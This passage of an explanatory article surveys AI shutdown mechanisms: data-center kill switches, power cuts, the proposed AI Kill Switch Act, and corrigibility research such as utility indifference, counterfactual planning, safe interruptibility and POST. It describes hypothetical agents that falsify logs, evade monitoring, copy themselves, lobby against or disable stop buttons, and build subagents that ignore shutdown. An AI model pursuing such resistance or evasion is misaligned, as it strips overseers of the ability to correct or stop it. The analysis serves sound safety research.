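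Nitzberg suggests building a shutdown mechanism into the chips in data centers. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar scheme in which chips would need a valid license to operate.

An agent can defeat an ordinary stop signal by blocking it, but blocking a keep-alive message would shut the agent down. Network faults would also stop chips, however. If each chip in a 100,000-chip data center were sent one message a minute, and one message in 100,000 failed to arrive, there would be about 1,440 unnecessary stops a day. Designers could let each chip miss several messages in a row before stopping, but a real shutdown would then take longer. Axios notes that existing versions of the technology would need to be made harder to circumvent, and that countries with access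 to the chips would have to coordinate.

### Cutting the power

Cutting a data center's power is the closest equivalent to the garage robot's relay. But the relay sits between one battery and one set of motors, while a data center may have several power sources, and the people who want to stop it may not control any of them.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, examine whether US authorities could use this method. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They treat a power cut as the last of six responses, because it is the costliest and least precise:

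| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
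| 4. Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network companies | They miss one of the connections, or the legal authority is unclear |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system moves abroad |

The paper's main scenario is deliberately moderate, because officials might disregard legal obstacles if civilization were at stake. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because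 the agent is supplying false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty finding where the agent is running, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The agent is hard to find partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, which means many smaller sites could host it.

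Cutting a data center's grid power may not shut it down, because data centers are designed to survive a power cut. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) reports that many switch to backup supplies automatically when they detect a disturbance on the grid. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. An official who disconnected a data center from the grid would trigger the same response, and someone would still have to go to the site and shut down its generators.

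Some sites hardly need the grid. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, July 2026) cited a count of 12 projects that planned to use on-site power as their main supply, with a total announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts.

The US government issues emergency orders about data centers' electricity to reduce demand on the grid, but these orders leave the computers running. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy Department has repeatedly allowed grid operators to switch data centers to their own generators during heat waves. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes another such order in October.

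The legal obstacle is at least as serious. Electricity law doesn't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (Heatmap News, 2026) notes that an agent might have time to copy itself first. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against any agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

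Only some of these obstacles would apply to a system that was merely mistaken. An agent with false beliefs about its task has no particular reason to falsify logs or move itself to another data center, so its developer or operator could probably stop it with one of the first four responses. Backup power and slow courts would matter if they refused to stop it, perhaps because they believed the agent's report that nothing was wrong.

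### Who may order a stop

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill would require some developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems, to report incidents, and to preserve records of what went wrong.

Tom's Hardware reports that the House bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

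The bill is not yet law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current session ends. The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch, Hale reported in September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

A duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism would help with the third response in the Brown paper, shutting down the model, but it might not help in the paper's scenario. The mid-sized firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and the developer would have no control over the adapted agent unless its license reserved some. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

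Deciding to use a kill switch is also difficult. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lisa Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains unclear who would use one, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work.

Vermeer doubts that companies would use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down a system would disrupt their operations and put them at a competitive disadvantage. The warehouse robot's monitor avoids this problem because it brakes at 2.55 meters without a person having to order the stop.

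## Can a system be built to ignore its own predictions about the button?

An external stop button works only while the system does not interfere with it. A system that expects a button press to change its reward has a reason to prevent or cause the press. Some designs try to remove that reason by changing the system's reward, the world model it plans with, or the way it learns.

### Compensation for being stopped

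*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an AI agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, which score 2 each, or ten electric cars, which score 1 each. At the end of the sixth step, people who have turned against petrol cars press a button. After that, a petrol car scores −2, so the agent switches to electric ones.

The agent can also lobby to move the press earlier or later. During a step of lobbying, it builds nine petrol cars instead of ten and moves the press by an amount that Holtman calls its lobbying power, such as 0.6 of a step. Leaving aside Holtman's discount for later rewards, the agent loses one petrol car, worth 2, and gains 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 6 by delaying the press, so it lobbies for a delay.

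Designers could remove this incentive by raising the reward for electric cars after the press:

| Score for an electric car after the press | Gain from a delay of 0.6 of a step | What the simulated agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | Lobbies for a later press |
| 1.5 | 3 | Lobbies for a later press |
| 2.0 | 0 | Doesn't lobby |
| 2.5 | −3 | Lobbies for an earlier press |

At a score of 2.0, a step is worth 20 to the agent whether or not anyone has pressed the button. By the same arithmetic, any score between about 1.7 and 2.3 would prevent lobbying at a power of 0.6. At a power of 5, the score would have to be between 1.96 and 2.04, so designers have less room for error with a more influential agent. The right score can also change. If the agent doubled the output of its petrol line but not its electric one, 2.0 would no longer be enough.

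Utility indifference has the agent calculate the compensation itself. Stuart Armstrong first proposed the idea in 2010. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he describes the aim as an agent that purely pursues one utility function before a change and another after it, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

Soares and colleagues study a version in which the agent takes an action *a*, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. U_N is the utility function for its normal work, and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. The agent's overall utility is

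- U_N if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where the compensation is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second subtracts the score it expects for shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. In the car factory, a press after the sixth step leaves 19 steps. Without discounting, these are worth 380 with petrol cars and 190 with electric ones. The compensation is therefore 190, and the agent scores 380 whether or not the button is pressed.

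Both terms are the agent's own expectations, so the compensation is only as accurate as its world model. But some errors cancel out, because the agent's indifference to the button depends more on its beliefs being consistent than on their being accurate. Suppose the agent wrongly expects the remaining petrol production to be worth 500. It then sets the compensation at 310 instead of 190, and still expects the same score with or without a press. If somebody who knew the true figures set the compensation at 190, the agent would expect 380 after a press and 500 otherwise, and would give up as much as 120 to prevent the press.

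The compensation offsets only what the agent expects to lose or gain from the press itself, so the agent may still interfere with the button for other reasons. Holtman tested this by letting the agent press or disable the button in a way that also changed how many cars it built in that step. The agent interfered when doing so raised production by 1% and left the button alone when it cut production by 1%. Carey's robot takes its detour around the button for the same reason. An agent that wrongly predicted a 1% gain would interfere too. Holtman recommends building the button so that disabling it takes substantial resources, because the agent would then have to make a larger error before it interfered.

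### Acting as if nobody will press the button

With the compensation in place, the agent expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button:

E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

The probability of a press has dropped out, and so has U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a pure U_N agent would if it believed that nobody was going to press the button. (Another family of designs leaves the agent's predictions alone and gives it preferences that ignore the odds of a longer life.)

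An agent that plans this way won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press or to prepare for one. Suppose the garage robot is programming a helper. Making the helper obey the stop button takes an extra minute, which lowers U_N from 100 to 99. If the helper ignored the button, a shutdown would go badly, and U_S would be −1,000 instead of 0. But the compensation would rise to 1,100, bringing the total after a press to 100. The robot compares 100 for the helper that ignores the button with 99 for the one that obeys it, and builds the one that ignores it.

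Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how bad the shutdown. The result also applies when the agent rewrites its own code, so the agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to keep its shutdown behavior. This violates their fourth desideratum, which covers subagents and successors. Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces a similar flaw in Armstrong's original proposal to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, which means that anything that damages the agent's performance after the button is pressed also increases its compensation.

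The formula can also reward the agent for arranging a press. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

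The arm doesn't change the coin. The agent is choosing actions that make "no press" good news. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might commit to acting destructively whenever an outcome was worse than it expected, so that people would press the button for it.

Holtman reproduced the problem in the car factory. The agent could gamble one step's production, building 20 cars if it won and none if it lost, and an arm would press the button after a loss. An agent with the compensation formula from Soares and colleagues took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning. An agent without any compensation refused at 60% and accepted at 70%. It needed better odds because a loss would also make the button press happen sooner.

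Very accurate predictions cause a different problem. If the agent is certain that somebody will press the button, "no press" has probability zero, and an average over cases that cannot happen is undefined. The car factory agent predicts the press exactly, so it has this problem immediately. When Holtman had the simulator substitute zero for the undefined term, the agent started lobbying again.

Holding the probability of a press constant doesn't solve the problem. Arbital describes an AI that plans as if the chance were always 25%. The AI could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and calculate that it has a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed cutting the link between the button and its causes inside the AI's calculations. Arbital's discussion suggests that such an AI might still misbehave, because it would give little or no probability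 to the world it is actually in.

### A proof for an agent with perfect foresight

Holtman, whose paper first appeared in 2019, calculates the compensation at the moment of the press. The agent estimates how much an agent with the normal reward function would score from the factory's state at that moment, then subtracts what an agent with the post-press reward function would score. Neither estimate depends on how likely the press was, so the method still works when the agent is certain about the press, and the arm gives the agent no advantage. In the simulations, the agent didn't lobby at any of the powers tested, from 0.2 to 5, and it was indifferent to the gamble at even odds.

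Holtman also proves that, under certain conditions, this agent pursues its normal goal before the button press and its post-press goal afterward. The agent in the model has perfect foresight because it evaluates every possible course of action using the true physics of its world. The simulator implements this by running a copy of that world. The proof therefore doesn't directly cover an agent with false beliefs.

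Holtman argues that the result extends to agents that learn, provided their predictions are consistent enough. That is plausible for the compensation, where errors can cancel. But the proof also requires that the agent's actions leave its reward function intact in the real world, and an agent with inaccurate predictions could damage it by accident.

The agent still prepares badly for the button press. In one simulation, it predicts exactly when the button will be pressed, yet it spends its last step before the press upgrading a petrol line that it will never use. In another, the electric line will be disabled at step 10. The agent could prevent this by giving up one car, but it doesn't, so it builds electric cars for three steps after the press and then builds nothing.

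Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent's expected score after a press falls below a minimum. With this penalty, the agent protects the electric line and stops building petrol lines that can't be shut down. But the penalty depends on the agent's forecast, so an agent that wrongly thought the electric line was safe would do nothing to protect it. The penalty also misses a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because the post-press reward function counts finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can redirect, but the proof doesn't cover this.

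Holtman partly disagrees with Soares and colleagues about whether the agent would keep its shutdown behavior. In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent's reward function exists outside the modeled world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to defend it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the modeled world. The agent then judges any rewrite by its present reward function, and prefers not to become an agent that would behave differently after a button press.

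A large enough offer can overcome this preference. The agent refuses four free petrol cars to delete its compensation term but accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the threshold to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would lead the agent to devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely accidents, such as meteorite strikes. It would also make the agent easy to blackmail, because it would give in even if it thought the threat was probably empty.

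A false belief alone can cause one of the failures Holtman found. The compensation subtracts what an agent with only the post-press reward function would score, so the real agent gains if that imaginary agent scores badly. The real agent can cause this by building a device that detects the imaginary agent's reward function and sabotages the factory. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent has a different reward function. But it increases the compensation, so the real agent lobbies for an earlier press to collect it.

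Shielding the agent's computer could make its reward function impossible to detect from outside, but an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might still believe in a detector that could never work. Holtman points out that this belief is enough, because the calculation happens entirely inside the agent. A revised design moves the post-press reward function outside the modeled world, where no device could detect it.

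Even with this repair, meeting every desideratum doesn't guarantee good behavior. Holtman reports that later work found an agent that provably met them all and still did some lobbying for other reasons.

### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

The compensation terms are hard to check because they depend on several imaginary futures at once. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes changing the world model that the agent plans with instead:

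1. The agent learns a model of the world from its observations.
2. It plans in an altered copy of that model, in which the stop button has no effect on what it can do.
3. It finds the action that leads to the highest expected reward in the copy.
4. It takes that action in the real world, unless a separate rule has put it into stop mode.

The copy still contains the button, and people in it may press it. But the agent in the copy keeps working after a press, so it has no direct reason to put any effort into preventing one. The designers have in effect deliberately given the planner a false belief. They know what the error is, unlike with an accidental one, and the model the agent learned remains as accurate as before.

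One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button could keep it from getting more reward, and would remove the button. Holtman replies that this objection confuses two agents. Only the agent in the copy maximizes the reward function, and nothing can stop that agent. The real agent just carries out the chosen action.

The same method can protect corrections to an agent's goals. In another of Holtman's examples, people use a terminal to send the agent improved reward functions. The agent can either make ten paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a reward function that returns 10^10,000 whatever it does. An agent that plans with an accurate model takes over the terminal, and would fight people for it even with a 1% chance of winning. If the agent instead plans with a copy of that model in which later signals from the terminal don't affect its reward,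 it makes the paperclips.

Holtman notes that this agent behaves exactly like an earlier one that used compensation terms. In this case, counterfactual planning makes the design easier to understand without changing the behavior. The method also needs a world model that designers can alter, and Carey doubts that current systems have a suitable one. Holtman thinks the method fits most naturally with agents that plan using an explicit model, but that designers could easily adapt the stop rule for other agents.

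### What triggers each interlock

Holtman's design has three interlocks, any of which can put the agent into stop mode. The agent then does nothing from that point on, although a more advanced version could follow a prepared shutdown procedure.

| Interlock | Stops the agent when | What it reads | Effect of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Somebody presses it | The state of the button | None |
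| Timer | The agent has run for a set number of steps | A clock | None |
| Power limit | The agent expects to score more than a set amount | The agent's own predicted utility | It may stop the agent too late, or for no reason |

The timer is there in case the overseers can no longer act. The power limit is meant for an agent that becomes more capable so quickly that nobody reaches the button in time. Suppose the limit is 1,000 and the agent predicts that a plan will score 800, when it would really score 5,000. The limit doesn't stop the agent, but the button and the timer would still work.

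To preserve this independence in a real agent, the button's signal has to reach the interlock directly. Real agents plan from an estimate of the world's state, which they form using imperfect sensors. If the interlock relied on that estimate, the agent would keep going when the estimate wrongly indicated that nobody had pressed the button.

Reading predictions does have one advantage. An agent that sees a way to give itself an enormous reward will predict an enormous score, so the power limit can stop it before it tries. This is useful even if the attempt would have failed, because an agent can do a lot of damage while trying.

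### How the interlocks can still fail

An agent that doesn't care about being stopped may still care about what people do when they think they can stop it. Holtman imagines a paperclip-making agent that considers threatening to kill everyone unless they help. The agent plans using a copy of the world in which the button wouldn't stop it, but the people in that copy resemble real people, so they are more likely to give in if they can't reach the button. This gives the agent a reason to block the button, unless it expects the overseers to always reach the button first.

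The people in the copy can behave in other unexpected ways. In one of Holtman's earlier simulations of an agent with a terminal, these people physically attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work, so the agent was planning for a conflict that the alteration had created.

The agent might also damage an interlock with no interest in stopping at all:

- *It wants the parts.* A terminal is a source of scrap metal for a paperclip maker. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of metal nearby.
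- *Its learned model is wrong.* The best action in the planning copy may damage an interlock as an unforeseen side effect in the real world. The garage robot that mistakes its relay for junk is a case of this.
- *It is exploring.* Many learning systems sometimes take random actions to gather information, and one of these could happen to break an interlock.

An agent with a false belief can bypass the button and the timer, as it can other hard overrides. Holtman says no known technique can provably reduce these risks to zero, and recommends several layers of protection.

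One possible layer of protection is a set of alarmed zones around the agent's computer and reward sensor. Suppose the designers cap the agent's reward so that it can gain at most B by tampering, and set the penalty for triggering an alarm at 200B. If the agent thinks it has a 99% chance of avoiding detection, it expects a penalty of 0.01 × 200B = 2B, which is more than it could gain. But if it is overconfident and puts the chance at 99.9%, it expects a penalty of only 0.2B and may decide to tamper.

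Holtman's honeypot is designed to catch an agent that finds a way past the alarms. It is another alarmed zone, with a smaller penalty and a button inside that gives more reward than tampering could. An agent with limited resources that can fool the sensors should go there first. Pressing the button shuts the agent down in the real world, but the designers leave the shutdown out of its planning copy, so the agent has no reason to disable the mechanism beforehand.

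None of this reliably stops subagents. The power limit measures what the agent expects to achieve with its subagents' help, so it might stop the agent before the agent finishes building a powerful subagent. If the agent passes the limit only after starting the subagent, the interlock stops the agent and leaves the subagent running. Holtman calls the general problem of stopping subagents unsolved.

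### Learning from interruptions

A system that doesn't plan around the button may still learn to avoid it from experience. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside isn't worthwhile, even though its owner still wants the boxes.

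Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behavior instead of an event in its environment. Pressing the button makes the robot follow a different policy, such as standing still. Whether interruptions bias the robot's learning depends on how it updates its estimates.

*Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Both keep an estimate of the value of each action in each situation, and update it after every step:

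new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of a next action)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action the robot takes.

Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, and that each trip ends after one box. Once outside, the robot values picking up the box at 1 and shutting down at 0. It currently values going outside at 0.9. It goes out, earning nothing for that step, and the operator shuts it down:

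- Q-learning: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9
- Sarsa: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.45

The Q-learning robot still prefers going outside to sorting boxes for 0.6, but the Sarsa robot now prefers to stay in. After a dry trip or two, the Sarsa robot would prefer going outside again, but if half its trips ended in a shutdown, its estimate of the value of going outside would average about 0.45 in the long run.

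Interruptions don't bias Q-learning, because it assumes the robot will always take the best action next. Every interruption contradicts this assumption, but Q-learning can't learn that it is false. As Arbital explains, the robot may learn that shutting down in a certain place earns little, but it doesn't learn that the place itself is bad.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under standard conditions and that Sarsa doesn't. A small change fixes Sarsa by making it update, after an interruption, using an action it would have chosen itself instead of the one the operator imposed.

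### What safe interruptibility leaves out

The guarantee concerns long-run learning and allows some button presses to fail. If every press worked, the robot might never explore enough to learn its task, so in the proof it ignores some presses at random and obeys a growing share over time. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the robot ignores a fraction c/log(t) of presses at step *t*. With c set to 1, it would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Designers can choose a smaller c, but the robot then explores less where people interrupt it. For an emergency stop, ignoring even a few presses could be unacceptable.

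Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the task's reward correctly. Interruptions do not correct a mistake in the reward. A Q-learning robot with a sign error in its reward would stop when told to, then resume the same behavior. That is acceptable if people use the pause to repair the robot, but they have to know that it needs repair.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover small, fixed worlds where the robot can always return to any situation. Orseau and Armstrong extend the idea to an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, but no real computer could run that agent. They don't know whether all learning methods, such as those that search directly for a good policy, can be made safely interruptible.

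*Policy gradient* methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, are of this kind. They adjust a system's behavior directly to increase the reward it receives. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, includes one where an agent is often interrupted in a narrow corridor but can disable the interruptions by taking a longer path over a button. The paper classifies Q-learning as safely interruptible, but not Sarsa or policy gradient methods, though a simple modification sometimes makes those two safely interruptible as well.

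Training several systems together adds another complication. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that designers can make any policy interruptible, but doing so may change the joint behavior the agents learn.

Safe interruptibility also doesn't give a system any reason to keep the button. According to Arbital, Orseau and Armstrong consider only agents that can't modify themselves. Interruptions don't teach a Q-learning robot to avoid the button, but it could still remove the button for an unrelated reason.

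Sometimes people want a system to take the button into account. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that someone interrupts every night at 2 a.m. for an hour. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should arrange its work so that the pause does little harm. If it had learned to act as if it would never be interrupted, it might be carrying a box down a ladder when the pause begins. They think that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

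## Can a system's preferences remove its reasons to resist shutdown?

Utility indifference compensates an agent for what it loses when people shut it down. Thornley first works out which preferences give an agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button.

### Why ordinary preferences lead to resistance

In Thornley's model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The choice affects only how likely a press is, by the agent's own estimate. The first theorem covers agents that meet six conditions:

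- *Option set independence:* adding or removing other options doesn't change how the agent ranks two options.
- *Backward induction:* it judges an action by predicting what would follow at the next step.
- *Indifference to attempted button manipulation:* it cares about what happens after it tampers with the button, but not about the tampering itself.
- *Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries:* it doesn't care if probability moves between outcomes that it ranks equally.
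- *Transitivity:* if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Better chances:* it prefers X to Y exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Such an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the future it predicts without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the future it predicts after one. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the button will be pressed if it leaves the button alone and a 10% chance if it interferes. It doesn't mind the act of interfering, so the two choices differ only in how likely it is to get the future it prefers.

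One option is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this could give much assurance, because the agent could also build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one or get another agent to block it. Training against each known method might teach the agent a list of forbidden methods instead of a general aversion, and nobody can yet tell which it has learned. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent when it sees an unusually good opportunity.

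Another approach is to design an agent that has no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley's second theorem shows why this is hard if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can rank the two runs equal in at most 6 of those pairs, because adding one fact to either run breaks a tie. In the other 30 or more pairs, it has a reason to prevent or cause a button press.

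The third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices now to get the outcome they prefer. In Thornley's example, an agent that would give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step would also give up the same 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so designers can't rely on such sacrifices to deter tampering.

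### No preference between a short run and a long one

Thornley proposes giving up completeness. A trajectory is one possible course of an agent's life, up to its shutdown. Under *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), the agent can prefer one trajectory to another only if both last equally long. If a POST garage robot will be shut down at noon either way, it would rather sort ten boxes than nine. It has no preference between sorting ten boxes before a noon shutdown and sorting twenty before an evening shutdown. Changing either number of boxes doesn't create a preference, so this is a gap in the robot's preferences rather than a tie.

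A robot with no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down in the evening chooses at random if each option guarantees its outcome. Real choices rarely come with such guarantees. Usually either shutdown time is possible whatever the robot does, and its actions only shift the odds. A traveler who has no preference between an aisle seat and a window seat won't pay a dollar for a better chance at the window. Likewise, the robot won't give up anything to make one shutdown time more likely, so it won't choose at random whether to resist shutdown when resisting uses resources.

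With some further assumptions about consistency, this leads to a rule called *Neutrality+*. An ordinary agent gives each option the score

Σ Pr(length | option) × (expected value of the option at that length)

A Neutrality+ agent drops the probabilities:

Σ (expected value of the option at that length)

The agent acts as though nothing it does could affect when people shut it down. Designers can build in a fixed weight for each possible length of time before shutdown, which the agent's actions can't change.

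Suppose the owner might shut the garage robot down at noon and, if not, will shut it down in the evening. The robot can hide the button before noon, but doing so leaves it time for one fewer box.

| | Leave the button alone | Hide the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at noon | 90% | 10% |
| Boxes sorted if it stops at noon | 10 | 9 |
| Boxes sorted if it stops in the evening | 20 | 19 |
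| Ordinary agent's score | 11 | 18 |
| Neutrality+ score, with equal weights | 30 | 28 |

The ordinary robot hides the button and the Neutrality+ robot leaves it alone.

### Which beliefs still matter

The percentages don't enter the Neutrality+ score, so the robot can be badly wrong about them and still leave the button alone, as long as it isn't completely certain. If it believed that hiding the button made a noon shutdown *impossible*, leaving the button alone would allow both lengths, while hiding it would allow only the evening one. The rule doesn't cover that comparison, so a POST robot would choose at random and sometimes hide the button. The argument for POST assumes that competent agents never set a probability to exactly zero, since no evidence could then change that estimate. Designers would have to make sure the robot didn't have this fault, which is the same as the zero prior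 that kept the garage robot walking to the trash.

The robot also has to be roughly right about what it would achieve at each length. If it wrongly thought that moving the button would clear some space and let it sort one *extra* box by either time, hiding the button would score 11 + 21 = 32, so it would hide the button. The robot that mistakes its relay for junk has the same problem, because a tidier garage looks better to it at every length. POST removes a motive for resisting shutdown, but it doesn't stop the robot from blocking shutdown by accident. Several separate ways to stop the robot would help, since it is unlikely to block them all by mistake.

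A less obvious problem is that the length of a run can be evidence about the world. The robot might reason that if it hid the button and was still running in the evening, it must be more capable than it had thought, and could sort 25 boxes. Hiding the button would then score 9 + 25 = 34. But still running after leaving the button alone would also be good news, because it would suggest that the owner approves of the work. And still running after a feeble attempt to resist would be stronger evidence of ability than still running after a serious one, so a robot that reasoned this way would put little effort into resisting. These replies make the problem look manageable, but they are predictions about what future agents will believe.

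### Training agents to choose lengths at random

The training method rewards an agent less each time it repeats a run length, and keeps it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Suppose the agent plays four rounds, each short or long, and each repeat of a length cuts the reward for that length by 10%. An agent that always picks the long run gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 ≈ 3.44. Alternating would give 3.8, but an agent that can't remember its last choice can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose at random with equal odds each round, which gives about 3.71 on average.

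Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, used a reward of this kind to train agents on small grids. The agents move between squares to collect coins, and they can step on a button that delays the end of the game. Two scores measure the results:

- *Neutrality* is −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length). With two possible lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
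- *Usefulness* compares the coins the agent collects in runs of each length with the most it could expect to collect in that length. It then averages these fractions according to how often each length occurs.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. This is good evidence that the reward can teach agents to choose randomly between lengths without making them ineffective within each length. But it is only indirect evidence about shutdown, because the case for POST depends on what an agent does when its actions only change the probabilities of outcomes and when some of its predictions are wrong.

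### What a neutral agent gives up

Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having. Suppose a grid offers one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the delay button and gets two coins, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have a usefulness of 1, because that score compares each run only with others of the same length. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and the gap could grow without limit.

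Thorstad compares this with a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money. The argument fails because paying affects whether you go to jail.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their usefulness score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. POST also reduces usefulness less than the coin example might suggest. Only shutdown ends a trajectory, so a neutral robot still has a reason to charge its battery and avoid cars. It can also give up early output to produce more later. With equal weights, a robot that spends the morning building shelves sorts no boxes by noon and 35 by evening, so it scores 35, compared with 30 for sorting steadily.

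The remaining loss is hard to avoid. An agent that extended its run whenever this let it do more good would need to recognize when doing so amounts to resisting shutdown. That requires understanding what people want, and POST is meant for agents that may not understand this.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose that throwing boxes across the garage would let the robot sort 11 by noon instead of 10, and 21 by evening instead of 20. The owner would almost certainly shut it down for this. An ordinary robot would take that into account, but the neutral robot compares the totals, 11 + 21 = 32 and 10 + 20 = 30, and starts throwing. The owner can then stop it and retrain it to care about breakages, which is good enough if the boxes hold old magazines but not if they hold something irreplaceable.

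Hudson (2026) raises a related objection in *Corrigibility Transformation*, that such an agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. For example, the robot is carrying a wardrobe downstairs when the command arrives, and it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the command will fail. It could put the wardrobe down safely or start on the next flight. If it starts, it loses 1 if it then stops, because the wardrobe blocks the stairs, and gains 2 if it keeps running. An ordinary agent expects to lose almost exactly 1 by starting, so it puts the wardrobe down. A neutral agent with equal weights calculates −1 + 2 = 1, so it starts down the stairs.

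Designers could give long runs less weight, but the weights are fixed, so a weight low enough to suit the moment after a shutdown command would also make the robot neglect the afternoon on every ordinary morning.

### What each design needs the system to believe

Several other designs also change what a system is trying to do. They differ in what the system has to get right:

| Design | What the system tries to do | What it must be right about |
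|---|---|---|
| POST and Neutrality+ | Do well at each possible length | What it would achieve at each length, and that no length is impossible |
| Corrigibility transformation | Choose what would be best if it could refuse to be changed | What each action would then achieve, and that refusing would work |
| Ranked safety values | Satisfy safety rules before the task | Whether the off switch still works, and which effects are irreversible |
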